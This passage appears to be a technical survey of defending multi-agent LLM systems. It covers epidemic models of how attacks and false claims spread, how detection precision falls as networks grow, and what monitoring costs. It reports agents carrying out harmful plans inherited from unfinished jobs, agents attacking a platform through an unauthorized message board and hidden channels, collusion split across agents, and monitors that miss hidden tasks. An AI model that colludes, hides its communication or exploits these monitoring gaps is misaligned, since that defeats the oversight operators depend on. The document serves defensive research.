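When some agents have many more links than others, the average number of links underestimates the danger. A hub is more likely to catch an infection and can also pass it to more agents. In Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's model, this gives:

R₀ = λ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩

Here λ is the rate at which an infection crosses a link divided by the rate of recovery, k is the number of links an agent has, and ⟨k⟩ and ⟨k²⟩ are the averages of k and k² over all agents.

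Suppose λ is 0.2 and a network has 100 agents with four links each. R₀ is 0.2 × 16/4 = 0.8, so the infection dies out. In a second network, 90 agents have three links and ten hubs have thirteen. The average is still four, but ⟨k²⟩ is now 25, so R₀ is 1.25 and the infection can spread. Stopping it requires immunizing 20 agents if they are chosen at random, but immunizing just the ten hubs is enough, because the remaining agents have at most three links each and R₀ falls to 0.6 or less.

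The difference is much larger in scale-free networks, where a few nodes have a very large number of links. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani simulated infections with λ = 0.25 on networks of 10,000 to a million nodes. In a network where nodes had similar numbers of links, immunizing a random 38.5% of them eradicated the infection. In a scale-free network, random immunization had to cover almost every node to do so, but immunizing the 16% of nodes with the most links was enough.

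*Epidemic spreading with immunization rate on complex networks* (2011) shows that in very large scale-free networks, targeting hubs works only if they become completely immune. None of the memory vaccines gave complete protection across all the models tested, so an operator might do better to put a strict filter on everything a hub sends.

Measurements on language-model agents also suggest that a minority cause most of the spread. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, 43% of the agents infected early did not infect any others, while the top 20% caused 62% of the spread. The paper suggests screening what the most widely read agents write. Screening would work best if those agents also cause most of the spread, which an operator could check by counting readers.

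### R₀ in a study of collective hallucination

Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, applied the idea to false claims. The agents ran on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max and answered factual questions while reading each other's replies. The defense gives less weight to agents with a record of false claims, checks claims against outside evidence, and disables the least reliable agents. These are the results under attack, with the immune share calculated from 1 − 1/R₀:

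| Agents | R₀, no defense | Immune share needed | R₀, with defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.89 | 0% | 0.68 |
| 6 | 1.08 | 7% | 0.81 |
| 9 | 1.19 | 16% | 0.88 |
| 12 | 1.31 | 24% | 0.96 |

Without a defense, R₀ rises from 0.89 with three agents to 1.31 with twelve, passing 1 somewhere between three and six agents. Jamshidi emphasizes that the defense keeps R₀ below 1 even with twelve. But R₀ also rises as defended networks grow, and if the trend continues, it will pass 1 at about 15 agents, whether it grows by a fixed amount per added agent or per doubling of the network.

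Estimates for larger networks depend heavily on how R₀ is assumed to grow. If it grows by a fixed amount per added agent, R₀ without a defense would be about 4.5 at 80 agents, and 78% of agents would need to be immune. If it grows by a fixed amount each time the number of agents doubles, R₀ would be about 1.9 and the share needed would be 47%. Four measurements on at most twelve agents can't show which trend is closer.

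These values aren't counts of infections, either. Jamshidi models the probability Pᵢⱼ that agent i adopts a claim from agent j, based on the sender's confidence, how much the two agents disagree, and their positions in the network. R₀ is the sum of these probabilities divided by the number of agents:

R₀ = (1/N) ΣᵢΣⱼ Pᵢⱼ

An R₀ of 1 doesn't behave like a true threshold here. In the undefended network of three agents, R₀ was below 1, but the rate of false claims still rose by 18% between the first and last rounds. This may be because agents also make new mistakes, which this R₀ doesn't count. The table is evidence that false claims spread more easily in larger groups, but it is weaker evidence that outbreaks begin at a particular size.

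### Where the disease model fits badly

A standard epidemic model treats each contact with an infected individual as a separate risk, which healthy contacts do not offset. But when agents compare messages, honest agents can outvote a false claim, as they did for C in the speed-of-sound example and probably in *NetSafe*'s complete graph. Adding honest contacts can therefore protect an agent from false claims, and cutting links can make it more vulnerable to them. The epidemic model fits Agent Smith better, because one copy of the picture is enough to infect an agent.

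An agent's resistance also depends on how the harmful content reaches it. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) told agents to continue unfinished jobs in which a harmful plan was already under way. Across four model setups and 20 scenarios, the agents carried out the harmful action in 40% to 95% of cases, compared with 0% to 5% on normal tasks. These rates were 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when someone asked for the same harm directly. An R₀ estimated from direct requests could therefore be far too low for agents that take over each other's work.

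Agents can also start misbehaving without being infected by another agent. Wu, Ying and colleagues call this "accidental mutation" and point out that rare failures have more chances to occur in a large population. Keeping R₀ below 1 limits how far each case spreads, but the number of cases that start this way can still grow with the number of agents.

It can be hard to tell whether a cluster of cases spread from agent to agent. Wu, Ying and colleagues discuss an incident in which OpenAI agents used an unauthorized message board while attacking the AI platform Hugging Face. An outside investigation counted about 1,200 agents on the board and about 700 in the attack. The agents may have passed on the board's location through a hidden channel, but they could also have found it independently or received the same clue in their tasks. Immunizing hubs would do little if the agents learned the location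 from a common source outside the network.

Hidden channels are a practical problem too, because an operator can't identify hubs without knowing which agents can reach which others. Wu, Ying and colleagues tested a common tool that runs each coding agent in a separate container. With the default settings, a program in one container could read data from another, although nobody had set up a link between them.

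Even when content passes from agent to agent, growth may not stay exponential for long. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, R fell below 1 as the pool of uninfected agents shrank, and total infections grew roughly linearly. The typical gap between one infection and the next was ten time steps for every model, mainly because of how often agents were scheduled to act. Running the same agents twice as often could therefore halve the time available to respond without changing R₀.

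*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists other ways real systems break the assumptions behind the threshold. Agents share servers and login credentials, defenders react, and the network changes during an attack. Shared credentials are especially hard to fit into the model because an attacker who steals one login may gain control of many agents at once without sending any of them a message.

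## Detection accuracy and false alarms as the number of agents grows

Cutting links, repairing agents and tracing an attack to its source all depend on flagging the right agents. Published scaling tests rarely measure how many attackers a detector catches in a large network or how many honest agents it flags by mistake. An operator would want to know both before relying on the detector.

### What the scaling tests reported

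The table lists the largest test of each of the main defenses that try to identify harmful agents or messages. FLP cleans each agent's picture album separately.

| Defense | Size of training networks | Largest network tested | Attackers there | Task or attack | Results at that size | Precision or false positives at that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | 8 | 80 | Not reported (probably 20–23%) | Prompt injection | ASR, accuracy of replies | No |
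| BlindGuard | Not reported (probably 8) | 50 | 3 (6%) | Memory attack | ASR | No |
| XG-Guard, in SAIGuard's tests | Not reported (probably 8) | 80 | Not reported | Not reported | ASR, in a chart | No |
| SAIGuard | 8 by default | 80 | Not reported | Not reported | ASR, in a chart | No |
| INFA-Guard | Not reported | 50 | Not reported | Not reported | ASR | No |
| PropGuard | Not reported (examples have 8) | In a chart only | Not reported | Commonsense questions | In a chart only | No |
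| STAR | None | 7 | 3 (43%) | Answering questions | Correct final answers | No |
| ORBIT's monitor and guardian | None | About 5 | 1 or 2 | Fixing software bugs | ASR, bugs fixed | Yes |
| FLP | None | 800 | About 30% infected | Chatting about pictures | Infected agents found | Yes |

Only the last two rows include false-alarm results. ORBIT's networks had about five agents, and FLP examined its 800 agents one at a time, so neither test shows how common false alarms are when many agents influence each other. Shi and colleagues report a precision of 98.36% for SAIGuard, but they don't report precision for the networks of 20, 50 or 80 agents.

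Most of the other rows rely on ASR. Without a defense, ASR doesn't rise steadily with network size. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, it was between 23% and 27% with 20, 35, 50 and 80 agents, but 51% with 65. It fell as the network grew from 20 to 50 agents in the tests of both BlindGuard (from 29.5% to 20.9%) and INFA-Guard (from 20.9% to 17.3%). A low ASR in a large network may therefore mean that the defense works well or that the attack was weak at that size.

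### How a fixed number of attackers gets diluted

Three attackers make up 37.5% of a network of eight but only 3.75% of a network of 80. If each attacker misled two honest agents within three rounds, whatever the size of the network, the share of honest agents misled would be 35% with 20 agents, 13% with 50 and 8% with 80. ASR would therefore fall by more than three-quarters between 20 and 80 agents, even without any defense.

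Something like this happened in BlindGuard's tests, where Miao and colleagues appear to have used three attackers at every network size. Without a defense, 29.51% of the 17 honest agents in the smaller network, or about five, were wrong after three rounds. In the larger network, 20.92% of the 47 honest agents were wrong, or about ten. The number of wrong agents roughly doubled while ASR fell by almost nine percentage points.

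With BlindGuard running, the average number of honest agents that were wrong rose from 0.9 to 1.8, although ASR fell from 5.57% to 3.76%. BlindGuard removed just over 80% of the errors at both network sizes, so there is no sign that it became less effective. But the test only shows that it can handle three attackers among more agents, and a network with ten times as many agents may well have more attackers too.

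INFA-Guard's results look different, because the roughly 9% of agents still wrong at both sizes amount to 1.8 out of 20 and 4.6 out of 50. If most of them were attackers that the detector missed, Zhou and colleagues probably increased the number of attackers along with the size of the network.

MAPLE-Guard, the filter for shared memories, is one of the few defenses that researchers clearly tested with the same share of attackers at each network size. It helped only slightly in networks of 30 and 50 agents, though it might have looked more effective if the share of attackers had fallen as the network grew.

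The definition of ASR can also shift the result in the opposite direction. Shi and colleagues count a tool attack as successful when an honest agent carries out the attacker's action, and apparently one such agent is enough. If each honest agent has an independent 1% chance of doing so, the attack succeeds 5% of the time with five honest agents and 54% of the time with 77. The same defense would therefore appear to get worse as the network grows, but would appear unchanged if ASR were the share of agents affected.

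Researchers could separate these effects by testing each network size with both three attackers and a fixed share of attackers, and by reporting the number of wrong agents as well as the percentage.

### Precision when attackers are rare

Dilution makes a defense look better when researchers measure ASR, but it makes precision worse. Let r be the share of attackers that a detector catches, f its false positive rate, and b the base rate of attackers. Then:

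precision = rb / [rb + f(1 − b)]

With three attackers among eight agents, a detector that catches 95% of attackers and wrongly flags 2% of honest agents would flag an average of 2.85 attackers and 0.1 honest agents. Its precision, the share of flagged agents that are attackers, would be about 97%. With ten attackers among 10,000 agents, the same detector would flag an average of 9.5 attackers and about 200 honest agents, so its precision would fall to about 4.5%.

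| Agents | Attackers | Attackers flagged | Honest agents flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 2.85 | 0.1 | 97% |
| 80 | 30 | 28.5 | 1 | 97% |
| 80 | 3 | 2.85 | 1.5 | 65% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 2.85 | 20 | 13% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 9.5 | 200 | 4.5% |

The two rows with 80 agents show that size alone doesn't lower precision. If an attacker still controls 37.5% of the agents, precision stays at 97%. It falls only when that share shrinks, which seems likely in a large network, because an attacker who controls three agents out of eight would need 3,750 out of 10,000 to keep the same share.

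The calculation also assumes that the detector is equally accurate at every network size. A graph detector may be less accurate in larger networks, where agents can have many more neighbors than any agent in the training data.

AUC hides the problem because it doesn't depend on the base rate. If the detector's scores follow two normal distributions with the same spread, one for honest agents and one for attackers, catching 95% of attackers at a 2% false positive rate corresponds to an AUC of 99.55%. That figure is the same for eight agents and for 10,000. But AUC also gives the average number of honest agents that look more suspicious than a randomly chosen attacker:

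(1 − AUC) × number of honest agents

An operator who checks agents from most to least suspicious would, on average, check 0.02 honest agents before reaching a given attacker in a network with five honest agents, and about 45 in a network with 9,990.

Precision improves as an attack spreads, if infected agents count as harmful. Suppose the ten attackers have infected 200 others and the detector catches 95% of those too. It then flags about 200 harmful agents and 196 honest ones, a precision of about 50%. By then, the network has 21 times as many harmful agents as it started with.

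### The best measurements on large networks

*When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) comes closest to measuring detection on a larger text-based network. Its defense, AcMAS, flags an agent when its activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it writes, differ too much from a normal pattern. The reported F1 score was between 0.92 and 0.97 across networks of 8 to 80 agents and attacker shares from 0% to 40%.

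F1 is more informative than AUC here because it includes precision:

F1 = 2 × precision × r / (precision + r)

The detector in the table above would have an F1 of 0.96 with three attackers among eight agents, 0.77 with three among 80, and 0.09 with ten among 10,000. For AcMAS, an F1 of 0.92 means precision was at least 85%, because a detector with lower precision can't reach 0.92 even if it catches every attacker.

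The false positive rate at 85% precision depends on how many of the 80 agents were attackers. If 32 were, there could be five or six false alarms among the 48 honest agents, a rate of about 12%. If only three were, there could be one false alarm in every two checks, a rate of 0.7%. A detector with the lower rate would be far more useful in a large network. AcMAS also needs access to each model's internals, which an operator won't have for agents that belong to other companies or run on closed models.

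Above 100 agents, the clearest tests of defenses come from the work on harmful pictures. Cowpox ran on up to 512 agents, but its researchers measured how many agents became infected, not how well a detector picked them out. (Microsoft's platform had more than 100 agents, but its researchers were testing attacks.)

FLP's test of 800 agents shows that a good detection score can depend heavily on the share of agents infected. FLP flagged roughly 94% of infected agents and 6.4% of clean ones. With 30% of agents infected, about 86% of those it flagged were really infected. At the same rates, in a network of 10,000 agents with ten infected, FLP would raise about 640 false alarms per check, and fewer than 2% of the flagged agents would be infected.

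None of the graph detectors discussed so far has a published precision or false positive rate for a network of more than 80 agents.

### What happens when a detector cuts off 200 honest agents

If each of the 10,000 agents writes to five others, the network has 50,000 links. A round that wrongly flags 200 honest agents would cut about 1,000 honest links and 48 malicious ones, a ratio of about 21 to 1.

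How much this matters depends on what the links are for. If every agent is discussing the same question and hears from five others, about 960 agents lose at least one source but almost none lose all five, so the discussion would probably continue without much trouble.

In a hierarchy, the same false alarms do more damage. Suppose 10,000 workers report to 1,000 team leads, who report to 100 managers, ten directors and one coordinator. A worker's instructions pass through four agents above it. The chance that the detector flags at least one of those four by mistake is:

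1 − 0.98⁴ = 7.8%

On average, about 780 workers lose contact with the coordinator in a single round. This average includes a 2% chance that the detector flags the coordinator itself and cuts off every worker.

The damage from false alarms can also build up over successive rounds. Under the rule that Miao and colleagues give for BlindGuard, a link removed in one round is never restored. If false alarms hit honest agents at random each round, 18% of them would have lost their outgoing links after ten rounds and more than half after 35. In practice, the detector would probably keep flagging the same unusual agents, such as the few lawyers in a network of coders. Fewer agents would then be cut off, but the network could lose nearly all the agents that do a particular job.

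### Milder responses to an alarm

A false alarm does far less harm if the response is to ask the agent to write its message again. In a round where 10,000 agents each write one reply, 200 false alarms would add 200 replies, or 2%. ORBIT's monitor, which blocks individual actions, interfered wrongly in 28% of clean runs, but every run finished because the agents could try something else.

Asking an agent to rewrite a flagged message may not help if the agent is honest and right to disagree with the others, because its second message will probably say the same thing and trigger the same alarm. The system then has to let the message through, block it, or keep asking until the agent says something that doesn't trigger the alarm. The last option would push agents toward the majority view, even when that view is wrong. If an attacker controls the sender, the second message may also be as harmful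 as the first.

Human review avoids both problems but doesn't scale well. At one minute per alarm, checking 209 flagged agents would take about three and a half hours per round.

Some evidence suggests that repair preserves more useful work than cutting links. When Yan and colleagues replaced PropGuard's repair step with pruning, the share of tasks on which most agents gave the right answer or resisted the attack fell from 83.3% to 76.7% for prompt attacks, from 96.7% to 86.7% for tool attacks and from 93.3% to 85.0% for memory attacks. In *When Agents Go Rogue*, agents completed 97% of tasks under AcMAS, which corrects an agent's activations without isolating it, and 83% under defenses that isolate agents.

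Neither comparison directly measures the harm a false alarm does. Part of PropGuard's gain probably comes from turning real attackers back into agents that answer correctly. This helps a lot when three of the eight agents are attackers, as in its published examples. The benefit would be tiny with ten attackers among 10,000 agents, and how the defense treats wrongly flagged agents would matter much more.

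An operator could also match the response to the strength of the evidence. It might rewrite a message after a first alarm, check more closely after a second, and cut an agent's connections only after confirming an attack. This would limit the damage from false alarms but also give an attacker more time.

### How much better detection could get

Precision is 4.5% when an operator acts on every alarm from a single check. The table shows what some alternatives would achieve with the same detector and ten attackers among 10,000 agents. It assumes that errors are independent across rounds and checks, and that scores follow the normal distributions used for the AUC calculation.

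| Rule | Attackers flagged | Honest agents flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged in one round | 9.5 | 200 | 4.5% |
| Flagged in at least two of three rounds | 9.9 | 12 | 46% |
| Flagged in all three rounds | 8.6 | 0.1 | 99% |
| Second check that catches 95% of attackers and clears 95% of honest agents | 9.0 | 10 | 47% |
| Threshold set for ten false alarms per round | 7.3 | 10 | 42% |
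| Threshold set for one false alarm per round | 4.9 | 1 | 83% |

**Evidence from several rounds.** Waiting for repeated alarms depends more on the assumption of independence than the other options in the table do, although it looks like the best of them. Suppose that half of the false alarms come from 100 honest agents whose work always triggers the detector. Those 100 would be flagged in all three rounds, and precision would be about 8% instead of 99%. Waiting helps only if the detector makes different mistakes in each round, for instance because agents move on to new tasks.

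Waiting also gives the attack time to spread. Ten attackers with five links each can reach 50 agents in the first round, 250 more in the second and another 1,250 in the third, if every agent believes the claim and passes it on to five new agents. A system could rewrite or hold back suspicious messages while it waits to decide whether to cut an agent off.

INFA-Guard already uses evidence from earlier rounds in a limited way. It keeps a running average of each agent's infection probability, in which the newest value counts for 30%:

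average(t) = 0.3 × P(t) + 0.7 × average(t−1)

If an agent's probability has been steady at 0.1 and jumps to 0.9, the average rises only to 0.34. But INFA-Guard uses this average mainly to decide whether an infection is growing, and it counts any rise of 0.05 or more as growth, so a single strange reply is enough to stop the system from clearing the agent in that round.

The same threshold applies to agents that look honest. If an agent's average probability rises by 0.05, Zhou and colleagues' INFA-Guard labels its most suspicious neighbor as an attacker or as infected. If the average had been steady, a jump of only 0.17 in the agent's probability is enough to cause this. If 2% of 10,000 honest agents had such a jump in one round, INFA-Guard could flag up to 200 neighbors. In a large network, it would need a higher threshold or would have to wait for the rise to continue.

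A defense can also carry evidence from round to round by giving each agent a credit score. Feng and Pan's *SentinelNet* (2025) uses credits to detect malicious agents in debates, without a central controller. A long record could help separate an honest agent that makes one odd statement from an attacker that makes many. It would help less against an attacker that behaves well until its credit is high.

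A fast detector can select a few agents for a slower, more careful one to check. In the example, the second detector would check about 209 agents instead of 10,000. To raise precision to 90% while still catching 95% of the attackers passed to it, it would have to clear 99.5% of the honest agents that the first detector flagged.

That target is hard to meet because the second check sees only the honest agents that already looked suspicious. The guardian in *Least-Privilege Auditing* cleared only 23 of the 73 harmless tool calls it reviewed. If a second check cleared the same share of the 200 honest agents and still flagged every attacker, 137 honest agents would remain flagged, and precision would rise only from 4.5% to 6.5%. A check that uses different information should do better than one that rereads the same messages. It could test whether the code an agent wrote works or look up whether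 an agent's claim is true.

PropGuard follows a quick risk score with slower checks, and its results give some support for this approach on small networks. When Yan and colleagues removed the language model's final judgment of which messages are harmful, the attack success rate rose from 7.3% to 12.0% for tool attacks and from 7.7% to 13.7% for memory attacks. The share of tasks on which the group resisted a tool attack fell by ten percentage points.

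The second check can't recover an attacker that the first detector missed, so an operator could lower the first detector's threshold. Under the normal distributions, a threshold with a 10% false positive rate would catch 99% of attackers, but the second check would then have to examine about 1,000 honest agents and clear 99.9% of them to reach 90% precision.

An operator who can investigate ten false alarms per round could set the detection threshold to produce that many. This would lower the false positive rate from 2% to 0.1%, but the detector would catch 73% of attackers per round instead of 95%. At one false alarm per round, it would catch 49%. To catch 95% with one false alarm per round, the gap between the average scores of attackers and honest agents would have to be 45% wider.

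A strict threshold works better over several rounds. If an attacker has an independent 49% chance of being caught in each round, the system catches 87% of attackers within three rounds and raises about three false alarms, for a precision of 74%. This again depends on attackers giving the detector a new chance to catch them in every round.

Unlike a threshold, a fixed detection budget caps the number of agents that can be flagged. Luo and colleagues set the limit at three per round. In a network of 10,000 agents with ten attackers, that limit would keep the false positive rate at 0.03% or lower, but it would leave at least seven attackers unflagged after the first round.

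A threshold needs careful calibration, though. Some detectors give almost every agent a high anomaly score, so a simple threshold would flag nearly the whole network. Miao and colleagues chose a fixed budget for their main tests partly for this reason.

Large networks have an advantage in calibration because they produce data quickly. Suppose an operator wants a threshold that one honest agent in 10,000 exceeds in each round, and needs about 100 such cases to estimate it well. A network of 10,000 agents would produce them in 100 rounds, while a network of eight would need 125,000.

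However, the calibration data must not include attackers. If the ten attackers are already active during calibration, they are only 0.1% of the agents but have most of the highest scores. An operator who didn't know they were there and set the threshold to allow one alarm per round would set it so high that the detector caught only about one attacker in ten. Someone therefore has to investigate the most suspicious agents before treating their scores as normal.

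## What monitoring costs per agent, per edge and per message

Second and repeated checks can raise a detector's precision, but each one adds expense and delay. How fast the cost grows depends on whether a defense embeds messages, runs a GNN or calls a language model.

### Embeddings and graph detectors

Embedding a message takes little time, though the total grows with the number of messages. In *ChannelGuard* (2026), a defense that filters messages between agents, scoring one message with the small embedding model MiniLM took about 5 milliseconds, while language-model calls in the tests with GPT-5 agents averaged 2.4 to 7.9 seconds. At 5 milliseconds each, one machine could embed 400 messages in two seconds and 50,000 in about four minutes, or faster if it processed many at once.

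A GNN processes every agent and every edge once per layer, which takes little compute in a sparse network. MiniLM turns each message into 384 numbers. If a detector such as G-Safeguard stores 384 numbers per edge, it needs about 77 megabytes for 50,000 edges. A complete graph of 10,000 agents has almost 100 million edges, which would require 154 gigabytes.

BlindGuard avoids this problem because it stores one description per agent. Its anomaly score uses each agent's average cosine similarity to all the others. Once every description is scaled to length one, this average can be computed by comparing the agent's description once with the mean of all the descriptions. The work therefore grows in proportion to the number of agents, N, rather than N².

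### One language-model check per edge

Language-model judges are where the money goes. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, give a cost formula that comes to this for a single check:

cost = input price × tokens read + output price × tokens written × samples

The last factor is there because some monitors ask for several verdicts and average them.

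*PowerLens* (2026), a March 2026 paper on agents that manage a phone's battery, lists prices for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model: $0.30 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. One of its calls read 614 tokens, wrote 174 and took 2.0 seconds. A monitor's check of that size would cost:

614 × $0.0000003 + 174 × $0.0000025 = $0.00062

The table shows the cost per round if every edge carries one message and the monitor checks each one:

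| Agents | Edges with five links each | Cost | Edges in a complete graph | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40 | $0.02 | 56 | $0.03 |
| 80 | 400 | $0.25 | 6,320 | $3.91 |
| 10,000 | 50,000 | $31 | 99,990,000 | $61,900 |

When each agent has five links, monitoring costs about $0.003 per agent per round at every network size. In the complete graph, it rises from $0.004 to $6.19 per agent as the network grows. The agents' own costs rise in a similar way because every recipient also has to read its messages. Monitoring could therefore remain a fairly steady share of the total cost, even as that total becomes unaffordable.

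Checking each message once, instead of once per recipient, saves far more than a cheaper model would. If each of the 10,000 agents sends the same text to all its contacts, the monitor checks 10,000 messages per round for $6.19, even in the complete graph. This saves nothing if agents write a different message to each contact, as an attacker might.

A careful monitor would probably cost more. In *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026), a monitor for agents on long tasks used 3,600 to 4,700 tokens per step, about 90% of them input. At the same token prices, each check would cost $0.0019 to $0.0024, and a round of checks on 50,000 edges would cost roughly $100.

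The cost of a check also depends on the length of the verdict. In the $0.00062 check, output is 22% of the tokens but 70% of the cost. A judge that wrote only a five-token score would cost about two-thirds less. Pramod and colleagues note that step-by-step reasoning multiplies the output by 10 to 100, and even a tenfold increase would make the check about seven times as expensive.

### Delay before delivery

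A monitor that approves messages before delivery adds the time of one check to every hop. At two seconds per check, a message that passes through four levels of a hierarchy arrives eight seconds late, and one that crosses a chain of 80 agents arrives more than two and a half minutes late.

That assumes the monitor can check all waiting messages at once. A single judge working through 50,000 messages one by one would need almost 28 hours per round. To finish in ten seconds, the operator would have to run 10,000 checks in parallel.

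Delays can also reduce how much work agents complete. In one of ORBIT's task-allocation tests, waiting for the judge used up the time limit, so the agents completed only about 40% of their turns. Hagag and colleagues had to leave out the monitor's results for that test.

### What it costs to reread the history

ORBIT's monitor reads only the new message, while its guardian rereads the agent's whole log each time. If each turn adds m tokens, the tokens they read over T turns are:

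monitor: mT

guardian: m(1 + 2 + … + T) = mT(T + 1)/2

At 500 tokens per turn, the monitor uses 7,500 tokens per agent over 15 turns, and the guardian uses 60,000, eight times as many. Over 100 turns, the monitor uses 50,000 and the guardian about 2.5 million, about 50 times as many.

The gap in dollars is smaller because both judges write the same number of verdicts. With 174 output tokens per check and the Gemini prices, the costs per agent are:

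| Turns | Monitor | Guardian | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | $0.009 | $0.025 | 2.8 |
| 100 | $0.059 | $0.80 | 14 |

For 10,000 agents, 100 turns would cost about $590 with the monitor and $8,000 with the guardian.

Caching reduces the cost of rereading. The guardian's log only grows at the end, so a model provider can store its computation for the earlier part and charge less for it. Suppose stored tokens cost a tenth of the normal price. The guardian's input would then cost as much as 12,750 ordinary tokens instead of 60,000 over 15 turns, and 297,500 instead of 2.5 million over 100 turns. The 100-turn figure is still about six times the monitor's input, and the ratio keeps rising as turns are added.

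A monitor that uses the agent's own model can save more. The monitor in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) looks for a warning pattern in the model's internal activity. In testing, it reprocessed the conversation in a separate pass at each step. If it reused the agent's existing computations instead, the only extra work would be one dot product, a trivial calculation. Like AcMAS, it needs access to the model's internals.

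A guardian can read less by replacing older turns with a summary, but writing the summary also costs money. With a 1,000-token summary updated every ten turns, reading and summarizing cost about $0.15 per agent over 100 turns, compared with $0.76 for rereading everything. Updating the summary every turn would cost more than twice as much as updating it every ten, because output tokens are expensive.

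Summarizing a conversation may also drop subtle safety constraints, according to *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026). An attacker could exploit this by making the first step of an attack look too minor to mention.

However, reading the full history doesn't guarantee better detection. ORBIT's guardian did no better than its monitor against a lone attacker. Pramod and colleagues cite research in which monitors often did better when they saw less. They also cite a study in which an agent spread a hidden task over several code changes. Monitors that simply read more history missed it, while one that kept track of growing suspicion caught it. If that record took 200 tokens, for example, each check would read 700 tokens, or 70,000 over 100 turns.

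### Comparing every pair of agents

To find two agents that each make half of an attack, a guardian has to consider their actions together. Among N agents there are N(N−1)/2 pairs:

| Agents | Pairs | Cost of one small check per pair |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28 | $0.02 |
| 80 | 3,160 | $1.96 |
| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | $31,000 |

Monitoring for collusion has to cover every pair of agents, even in a sparse network with few edges, because two agents can collude through shared files without exchanging a message.

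These figures cover only actions in the same round. If each half of an attack can come in any of 15 rounds, 80 agents produce 711,000 pairs of actions, which cost $440 to check. Checking groups of three agents would cost far more, since 10,000 agents form about 167 billion such groups.

Reading all the logs in one call avoids listing the pairs. For 80 agents over 15 turns, one joint check per turn reads 4.8 million tokens in total, the same as 80 separate guardians. But the last check alone reads 600,000 tokens, and the judge would still have to notice two related lines among them. With 10,000 agents, the last check would read 75 million tokens.

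A better approach is to compare only actions that affect each other. In one of ORBIT's collusion attacks, the first agent moves the code that opens files into a new function and leaves out the safety check on file names, with a comment that the caller will do it. The second agent calls the function without checking. Ordinary programming tools can find which code calls which function, so a guardian could read just those two edits together. If each agent's work is connected to that of ten others, 10,000 agents have 50,000 pairs to compare, which costs $31 instead of the $31,000 for every pair. The guardian would miss colluding agents whose actions have no visible connection.

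If a coordinator splits a harmful job into harmless-looking requests for different agents, its log contains every request. Pramod and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring that log, which requires no pairwise comparisons.

### Token use in published tests

Zhou and colleagues measured the tokens that several defenses used, as a percentage of what the agents themselves used:

| Defense | Extra input tokens | Extra output tokens |
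|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | 0% | 0% |
| INFA-Guard | 7.2% | 9.3% |
| AgentSafe | 36.2% | 1.2% |
| Challenger (agents question each other's answers) | 52.1% | 7.9% |
| Inspector (a separate agent corrects messages) | 227.1% | 74.9% |

G-Safeguard uses no tokens because it never calls a language model. Inspector read more than twice as many tokens as the agents it protected, but didn't reliably keep them safer than G-Safeguard did. With GPT-4o-mini agents, commonsense prompt attacks succeeded less often under Inspector than under G-Safeguard (26.9% against 31.7%), but tool attacks succeeded more often (24.3% against 13.1%).

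Zhou and colleagues also report that agents protected by INFA-Guard used 35% fewer input tokens and 13% fewer output tokens than agents protected by G-Safeguard. The input saving is still about 30% after counting the tokens INFA-Guard itself uses. The reason for these savings is unclear, since G-Safeguard cuts links and should leave agents with less to read.

The saving may disappear in dollars. INFA-Guard rewrites infected replies with GPT-4o, while many of the tested agents ran on GPT-4o-mini. In *PowerLens*, the same job cost $0.0301 with GPT-4o and $0.0015 with GPT-4o-mini, for a similar number of tokens. At those prices, a token overhead of 7% to 9% would more than double the cost of running GPT-4o-mini agents. INFA-Guard should still scale better than a defense that reads everything, because it rewrites only the replies it flags.

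ORBIT's monitoring costs are harder to separate because its total includes the agents' model calls. Fifty runs of the coding task with GPT-5.4 agents and a GPT-5 Nano monitor cost $39.49 in model calls, or about $0.79 per run.

Oversight can even reduce a system's total token use. *Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (2025) tested a supervisor that steps in to prevent wasted work. The supervisor used about 15% as many tokens as the system had used without it, but total use still fell by 36%. The supervisor was designed for efficiency, so a security monitor that leaves honest agents alone wouldn't produce the same reduction.

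### How fast the agents' own traffic grows

The number of edges shows only how many messages agents could send. In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) recorded every message in 1,902 runs of coding teams. At first, the number of direct messages grew almost with the square of the number of agents, so doubling a team nearly quadrupled its direct messages.

Much of that growth came from introductions early in each run, and in the largest teams it leveled off as agents switched to broadcasts. Messaging also depended on the task. When each agent held part of a shared specification, almost everyone wrote to everyone, but when each handled one step of a 16-step process, agents exchanged direct messages with an average of only 0.28 of the 15 others they could have contacted. A monitor that charges by the message would cost very little in the second case, even though the permitted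 connections form a complete graph.

Other measurements also show growth between N and N². *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) found that the number of reasoning turns grew with the number of agents to the power 1.724. *Active Learning for Communication Structure Optimization in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reported that total token use rose from 2.4 million with 10 agents to 7.4 million with 20, a power of about 1.6. If the 1.724 trend continued, going from 8 agents to 80 would multiply the turns by 53. But that trend comes from small teams, and the leveling off in Destefanis and Aste's data suggests it may not hold for much larger ones.

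An operator can lower monitoring costs by reducing traffic first. Yang and colleagues trained their networks to drop unhelpful links, which cut token use on the test questions by about half at both sizes. Moving communication into files is another option. When Destefanis and Aste required eight agents to coordinate through shared files, output tokens fell by about 42% on the task with the most messages, but the same rule added costs on the other task. A guardian that reads only messages would also miss whatever agents write in the files.

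### Cheap filters before expensive judges

If a fast filter screens messages first, the judge reads only those that look suspicious. If an embedding-based detector flags 2% of 50,000 messages, the judge reads 1,000, and the cost per round falls from $31 to $0.62. An operator could also roughly estimate what the filter misses by sending the judge a random 1% of the messages that passed, which would add about $0.30.

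A filter can also choose which actions to check by their type. *AgentSys* (2026) calls its validator only when an agent uses a tool that can change something, so reading a web page doesn't trigger a check. Its worker agents also start with short contexts instead of a copy of the whole conversation, so they have less text to reread.

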